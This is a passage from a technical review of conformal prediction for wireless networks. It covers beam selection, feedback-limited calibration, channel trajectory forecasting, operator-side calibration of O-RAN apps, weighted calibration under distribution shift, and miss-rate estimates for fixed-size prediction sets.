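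Simeone and colleagues apply this to beam selection. A base station has a fixed list of beams and sends pilots on a few candidates. Users report the signal quality of each, and the station picks from those candidates. The station can't use the best beam if it isn't a candidate, but each extra candidate requires another pilot. The loss is the relative drop in signal-to-noise ratio from the best beam on the list, and the target average is 0.1. Over 10,000 steps, the shared and the localized thresholds both met the target, and the localized ones needed clearly fewer candidates.

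Localization weakens the long-run guarantee. The theorem guarantees only that the average loss ends up within κB of the target, where B is the largest possible loss and κ is the size of the local adjustment. Zecchin and Simeone mostly use κ = 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the permitted gap is then 1, so any average loss satisfies the theorem. The evidence at that setting comes from experiments. In their electricity-demand test, for example, coverage converged to 90%, and weekend misses were less frequent than with a shared threshold.

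Outside tests were less favourable. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI models rather than radio, tested the localized method on synthetic data streams with a 90% target. Coverage was 89.6 to 89.9% at the default step size but only 84 to 87% at a step size ten times smaller. Even at the default, the method violated its target more after a shift than a shared threshold did at its best settings. An engineer would have to tune the step size on the actual link.

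### When feedback is missing

All these updates depend on learning whether the last prediction set contained the correct answer. In signal-strength prediction, this takes no extra work because the next reading arrives anyway. The scheduler needs devices to report failed attempts. Beam selection is the hardest case because the base station can find the best beam only by sending pilots on the whole list of beams, which is the overhead the prediction set was meant to avoid. It can therefore do this only occasionally.

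If feedback arrives with probability p, dividing the step size γ by p corrects for the missing feedback. The threshold stays the same when no feedback comes. At p = 0.1 and γ = 0.03, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.27 and an observed hit lowers it by 0.03. The average movement is the same as with full feedback, but the jumps are larger. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) used this correction in robot learning.

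Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, add prior knowledge about the likely size of the errors. The long-run guarantee still holds, but as an average over which rounds happen to receive feedback, and convergence is slower when feedback is rare. In a test on indoor positioning, a model estimated a device's longitude from the signal strengths of 520 access points in three buildings. Feedback arrived for 50% of predictions in the first building, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Over 2,400 predictions, the miss rate converged to the 10% target. An earlier method that also used prior knowledge, but had no coverage guarantee, ended with a miss rate above the target.

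The correction assumes that p is known and that feedback is no more likely to be lost after a miss than after a hit. The second assumption is doubtful on a radio link, because a deep fade could destroy both a packet and the report of its loss. The update would then include too few misses, and the system would reserve too little. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem of reports that arrive but may be wrong.

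In adaptive modulation and coding, a link keeps adjusting its data rate to its quality. The receiver acknowledges each block of data, and networks already use this feedback. The standard method, outer-loop link adaptation, becomes slightly less cautious after each success and much more cautious after each failure, much like the update of θ. *SALAD* (Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues, 2025) improved on this method without conformal prediction. On a 5G testbed, it gave up to 15% more throughput while keeping the long-run block error rate on target. *Distribution-Free Adaptive Modulation and Coding via Online Conformal Inference under Non-Stationary Fading* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses online conformal prediction, with a step size that depends on how fast the channel changes. In simulations at 3 to 500 km/h, the miss rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the 10% target, and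 82.4% of the prediction sets contained a single option. Any conformal method would have to beat well-tuned feedback loops like SALAD, preferably on real hardware.

### Predicting a whole channel trajectory

A scheduler or beamformer may rely on a forecast of many future moments at once, and an error at any one of them can make the plan fail. *TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, August 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, therefore counts a forecast as correct only if every step is covered. The method also predicts the full channel, a grid of 16 antennas by 16 frequencies with an amplitude and a phase in each cell. Its generative model uses 10 past frames to predict the next 20, which span about two-thirds of a millisecond.

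The prediction set for each future frame is a ball around the predicted grid. Its radius is the product of three numbers. The first reflects how large errors usually are that many steps ahead, and the second depends on whether the forecast looks easy or hard. The third is a common multiplier, the smallest of the candidates that pass a statistical test on held-out trajectories. With 90% confidence in the calibration, at most 10% of trajectories will have any frame outside its ball.

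Rezaei and colleagues used 300 simulated trajectories for calibration and 700 for testing, with users moving at 30 to 120 km/h. The target was 90% coverage of whole trajectories:

| Method | Trajectories fully covered | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each future frame | 71.0% | 10.73 |
| Adaptive methods, frame by frame | 73.3–79.0% | 11.40–12.13 |
| Adaptive methods, whole trajectory | 89.1–91.9% | 20.25–21.80 |
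| 10% miss allowance split among the 20 frames | 96.8% | 20.00 |
| Split method with an error profile over the frames | 90.3% | 14.30 |
| TRACE-CRC | 93.3% | 13.64 |

Calibrating each frame separately left 29% of trajectories with at least one miss. TRACE-CRC met the target with much smaller balls than most other methods that met it. Most of the gain came from letting the radius grow for forecasts further ahead. Adding this error profile to the common multiplier cut the average radius from 24.37 to 15.78. The simpler split method with such a profile had a radius only about 5% larger than TRACE-CRC's.

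TRACE-CRC deals with misses inside a forecast, but it lacks the online method's protection against change. Frames within a trajectory may depend on one another in any way, but the trajectories must be exchangeable. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability can fail if, after calibration, users start moving faster, noise increases or obstacles begin to block the signal. Their simulated trajectories were independent draws from fixed conditions, and the adaptive methods processed them in an arbitrary order. Because there was no drift to adapt to, the comparison doesn't show which approach would do better on a channel that changes.

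## How can network operators use the guarantee when conditions or budgets differ?

Network operators often run AI models they did not build. In the open radio access network (O-RAN) architecture, controllers run apps from outside vendors for jobs such as scheduling and power control, and a higher-level controller chooses which app to run. Simeone and colleagues describe the usual practice as "best-effort". The controller picks an app on the assumption that its training data resemble current traffic and radio conditions, with no guarantee of how often the app will miss its performance targets.

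In their alternative, which they call conformal calibration, the operator changes only the app's settings or processes its outputs. This requires no retraining, so the vendor can keep the model closed. Before deployment, the operator uses held-out data to keep the probability of missing a target at or below α. During deployment, online corrections keep the long-run average on target, even if conditions change or two separately calibrated apps interfere with each other. Afterwards, the operator estimates how another app would have performed in the same conditions.

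The first step assumes that the calibration data resemble current conditions. This is easier to satisfy than the same assumption about the training data, because a few dozen or a few hundred recent examples may be enough, though operators often lack even those.

### From a prediction set to a decision

Suppose an unlicensed transmitter has to keep its average interference at a licensed receiver below a limit. The interference is the transmit power times the channel gain to that receiver, and the transmitter has to predict the gain. A best-effort design sets the power as if the prediction were correct.

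Simeone and colleagues instead use a prediction set that contains the true gain with probability at least 1 − β. They require the interference to stay at or below a level γ for every gain in the set, so the highest gain determines the power. The interference then exceeds γ with probability at most β. If the interference never exceeds M, its average is at most γ + β(M − γ). For example, with M = 5 and β = 0.1, setting γ = 0.55 keeps the average within a limit of 1.

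The power this leaves depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the gain usually stays near 10, in arbitrary units, but drops to about 2 in a fifth of cases. An interval centred on 10 that reaches down to 2 also reaches up to 18, so the transmitter has to keep its power low enough for a gain of 18. If the AI model generates several possible future gains, some near 10 and some near 2, the set can consist of two short ranges, say 1 to 3 and 9 to 11. The highest gain in the set is then 11, so the transmitter can use about 64% more power. Simeone and colleagues show this effect with one AI model and two nonconformity scores, but they plot only one channel realisation, so the average increase in power is unclear.

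Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that, with the right set, a risk-averse decision-maker loses no utility by planning for the worst case. Here, a risk-averse decision-maker judges each action by v, the highest utility it achieves with probability at least 1 − α, and picks the action with the highest v. For a given action, the outcomes that give at least v form a set with coverage of at least 1 − α, and the worst outcome in that set gives at least v. No other set with enough coverage has a better worst case, because the action would then achieve more than v with probability at least 1 − α, which contradicts the definition of v. Searching over actions and sets together therefore finds the same best action as maximising v directly.

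The right prediction set depends on the utility, and the proof assumes known probabilities for each input. A conformal set built from a generic score still supports a decision that is safe on average over inputs, but that decision is often more cautious than necessary.

Coverage also limits how often failures occur, but not how severe they are. Two transmitters might both exceed their limit 10% of the time, one by 1 dB and the other by 20 dB. To control severity, Simeone suggests the conditional value-at-risk, the average utility over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

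### Choosing an app's settings

Some apps make decisions without an intermediate prediction that the operator could turn into a set. The operator can still choose the apps' settings, such as how strongly a scheduler favours fairness. A statistical method called learn-then-test treats every candidate setting as unreliable until the data show otherwise. About five in a hundred unreliable settings would pass a 5% test by luck, so the method corrects for the number of candidates to keep the probability of approving even one unreliable setting below a chosen level.

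An adaptive version tests candidate settings in rounds and drops weak ones early. It measures evidence with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the setting is unreliable. In that case, the e-value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that doesn't favour the player. The probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is strong evidence that the setting is reliable.

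Simeone and colleagues compare the two versions on a scheduler that must limit latency for high-priority users. With the same amount of data, both met the requirement, but the ordinary version chose settings with a much higher energy-delay product for the other users. It also couldn't approve any setting for latency limits below 7 ms.

### Calibration data from other conditions

An operator may have plenty of calibration data, but from a different place or time. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Split conformal prediction then guarantees only

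coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A miss is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most TV. If the share of moving users rises from 30% to 38% and nothing else about the inputs changes, the distance is 0.08, and a 90% guarantee falls to 82%. This is a worst case, and actual coverage may be higher.

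An operator who knows the distance can subtract it from α in advance. If α is 0.1 and the distance is 0.08, the method has to run at a miss rate of 2%, which requires at least 49 calibration points instead of 9. If the distance is 0.1 or more, no allowance for misses remains, so the sets have to contain every answer.

Weighted conformal prediction restores the full guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that are typical of the new conditions:

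1. Give each input x the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_cal(x), the ratio of its probability in the new conditions to its probability in the calibration conditions.
2. Divide the weights of the N calibration inputs and the new input by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1. Assign each calibration input's share to its score, and the new input's share to infinity.
3. Use as the threshold the smallest value at which the shares at or below it add up to at least 1 − α.

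If someone shuffled the N + 1 examples, the probability that a particular one was the new one would be proportional to its weight. These probabilities replace the equal probabilities in the ordinary proof.

Correcting for a change in conditions can require more calibration data. Suppose 20% of users in the calibration data are moving, compared with 50% in the new conditions. Moving users get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and stationary users 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With 4 moving and 16 stationary examples, the calibration weights add up to 20. A new moving user adds a weight of 2.5, which is assigned to an infinite score and makes up 2.5/22.5, or 11%, of the total. That is more than α = 0.1, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer, although 20 examples would be more than enough for a finite threshold without the shift. With 40 examples in the same proportions, the infinite score's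 share falls to 5.9% and the threshold is finite.

### What another app would have done

In the "what if" analysis, the operator knows the weights. Suppose a controller ran a scheduler that favours users with good channels, and the operator wants to know what the backlogs would have been under round-robin scheduling, which gives users equal turns. The logs contain round-robin results, but only from conditions in which the controller chose round-robin. In *What If We Had Used a Different App?*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2024) correct for this by weighting each of those results by p(a|x)/p(a′|x), where a is the app that actually ran and a′ is the alternative. The ratio is the probability that the controller would choose a in conditions x, divided by the probability that it would choose a′ in the same conditions.

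They tested the method on a 5G emulator with eight users, an 80% target and 50 calibration points. An interval counted as correct only if the backlogs of all eight users were within their ranges. Over 200 repetitions, the weighted intervals met the target on average, no matter how strongly the controller's choice depended on conditions. Unweighted intervals met it only when the choice was close to random. The pattern was the same in a test that predicted the number of transmission attempts on a link with two antennas at each end.

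Operators can't answer every such question from the logs. If the controller never chooses round-robin under heavy load, the weight for that case is infinite. The intervals also depend only on the conditions beforehand. Using the backlogs that the first scheduler left might have helped narrow them.

### Estimating the weights from context

For a new place or time, the operator usually doesn't know the weights and may have no data to estimate them from. But the controller has information about the context, such as the location, the load or how fast users are moving. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights from this context in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

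They train a classifier on data from many past contexts. It takes an input and the descriptions of two contexts, and estimates which context the input came from. With equal numbers of examples from both, the odds from an ideal classifier equal the required weight. If it gives an 80% probability to the first context, the input is four times as likely there as in the second. At run time, the controller gives the classifier the descriptions of the new context and the calibration context, and uses the resulting odds as the weights in weighted conformal prediction.

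The guarantee now depends on the quality of the estimate. If ŵ is the estimated weight and w the true one,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(x)/E[ŵ(x)] − w(x)|,

where both averages are over inputs from the calibration context. If ŵ is always 1, the last term is the total variation distance, as with no weighting at all. A poor estimate can make the guarantee even weaker than that. The operator can't calculate the term for a new context, because it contains the unknown true weights, so the evidence that the estimates are good enough comes from experiments.

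In the first of three applications, Yoo and colleagues used measured 5G data to classify a user's traffic as broadband, machine-type, urgent or control. The classifier was right 82.2% of the time. They learned the weights from four contexts, calibrated on driving users in mixed locations and tested on stationary users in residential areas. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its targets. At α = 0.1, the new method met the target with an average of 1.26 traffic types per set, compared with 1.54 for the approach that subtracts an estimated distance from α. At stricter targets, the new method's sets varied widely in size.

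In the second application, a model predicted which of 32 users a third-party scheduler would serve next. The contexts were earlier backlogs and channel qualities. Each of 40 contexts had 150 examples, and the method learned its weights from up to 20 contexts. Ordinary conformal prediction again fell short of the 80% target, while the new method reached it with fewer than three users per set on average. Yoo and colleagues also used the sets to estimate the scheduler's average latency. Ordinary conformal prediction always underestimated it, whereas the new method's ranges contained the true value when α was 0.1 or less.

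In the third application, a receiver decodes an 8-bit block and returns a list that should contain the right one of 256 possible messages. Bursts of interference change how likely each message is given the same received signal, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption that the relation between input and answer stays fixed. With a 10% target, ordinary conformal prediction missed the true message 15.1% of the time. The new method met its targets, and with a 15% target its lists averaged 1.19 messages, close to the 1.15 achieved with the exact weights.

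This is encouraging, but the violation was mild. In the main setting, a burst lowered the signal-to-noise ratio only from 1 dB to 0.3 dB. No theorem covers this case, even with exact weights, and stronger interference could change the relation much more.

### When a budget fixes the size of the set

Sometimes the operator can't let the method choose the size of the set. A receiver may have the resources to block only two frequencies where it suspects interference, or a base station may have time to test only three beams. The set has to fit that budget, and the operator needs to know how often it will miss the true answer. Su and colleagues address this in their September 2026 paper.

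The naive estimate is the total probability that the model gives to the answers left out, which is too low if the model is overconfident. Backward conformal prediction instead uses the scores of N calibration examples. For an input x, let q(x) be the score of the most likely answer that doesn't fit the budget. The estimated miss rate is

α̂(x, D) = (s₁ + … + s_N + q(x)) / ((N + 1) q(x)),

where D stands for the calibration data and s₁ to s_N are the scores of its true answers. If the first excluded answer fits much worse than true answers usually do, q(x) is large and the estimate is low.

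For the demodulator with 19 calibration pilots, the scores add up to 13.72. For one sample, the network gave symbols A to D probabilities of 91, 6, 2 and 1%. If the budget allows only one symbol, the first excluded symbol is B, with a score of 2.81. The estimated miss rate is then (13.72 + 2.81)/(20 × 2.81), or 29%, while the naive estimate from the network's probabilities is 9%.

This method satisfies the average-ratio guarantee,

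E[1{y ∉ C(x)} / α̂(x, D)] ≤ 1,

where C(x) is the set, y is the true answer, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The average is over the calibration data, the new input and its answer. A miss with an estimate of 50% contributes 2 to the average before weighting by its probability, and one with an estimate of 5% contributes 20, so low estimates have to be rarely wrong.

The proof uses an e-value, which is the true answer's score divided by the average of all N + 1 scores, including its own. Because the scores are exchangeable, this ratio averages 1. In a miss, the true answer's score is at least q(x), so the e-value is at least 1/α̂. The quantity inside the expectation therefore never exceeds the e-value, so its average is at most 1.

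A controller that acts only when the estimate is 5% or lower will therefore act and miss in at most 5% of all cases. But the miss rate among the cases in which it acts can be higher than 5%. If only a tenth of inputs get such estimates, half of the sets for those inputs could miss without breaking the guarantee.

*Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier conference paper, derives a limit on the overall miss rate. The limit is the mean estimate plus a margin, which equals the standard deviation of the estimates divided by twice their mean. With a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the limit is 20%. The mean estimate alone is therefore a proven limit only when the estimates hardly vary.

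The other guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. It applies when the budget limits the average size of the sets, which lets hard inputs have larger sets than easy ones. One threshold and one estimated miss rate then serve all inputs, and

Pr( Pr(y ∉ C(x) | D) ≤ α̂(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the true miss rate for the operator's own calibration data. With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets give an estimate no lower than this rate. The average-ratio guarantee does not provide this assurance for an individual calibration set, but its estimates can vary by input.

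A simple way to satisfy the PAC condition is to add √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) to the miss rate on the calibration data. With N = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. It holds for all thresholds at once, so the operator can use the same data to choose the threshold. Su and colleagues use a tighter margin that varies with the threshold.

### Interference, localization and beams

Su and colleagues ran each of their three tests 500 times. They also tried a modified backward method that counts only calibration examples whose budgeted sets missed the true answer. This version has the same average-ratio guarantee as the original and never gives a higher estimate.

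In the interference test, a Wi-Fi receiver had to identify which of four subcarriers, or narrow frequency bands, had interference. Both backward methods kept the average ratio at or below 1 for every budget, while the naive estimate's ratio often exceeded 1, especially when the interference was weak and hard to locate. Temperature scaling didn't prevent this. In the conference paper's test with 16 subcarriers, half of which used less of the budget when blocked, temperature scaling gave much higher ratios than the naive estimate.

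The localization test used a base station that focuses its beam at a user's estimated distance. The set contained the distances around this estimate at which the user would still receive at least 90, 80 or 70% of the best possible gain. The backward methods again satisfied the guarantee. The naive ratios were far above 1, especially for the 90% requirement, because many misses had naive estimates close to zero.

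For beam identification, the base station could test an average of one, two or three of eight beams. The data came from a ray-traced outdoor scene with 85,157 user positions. The PAC method, which used the average budget, met its guarantee at δ = 0.1. The backward methods, which used the same number of beams for every user, also met theirs. The naive estimates failed both criteria in some settings. The modified backward method gave lower estimates and was slightly more accurate than the PAC method, but it failed the PAC criterion in most settings.

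Su and colleagues conclude that the conformal estimates were about as accurate as the naive ones in all three applications. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. Their conclusion holds for interference, given a suitable nonconformity score, and for the better methods in beam identification. But the original backward method was the least accurate for beams, and in localization the naive estimate was markedly worse than both backward methods.

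Two estimates can have similar Brier scores even if one greatly understates the risk. If the true miss rate is 2% and the estimate is 0.1%, the error adds less than 0.0004 to the Brier score, but misses are twenty times as common as the operator expects. The guarantee rules out this case because the average ratio is 20. So the guarantee mainly protects against serious underestimates, which matters most to an operator who uses the estimate to decide whether a set is safe to act on.
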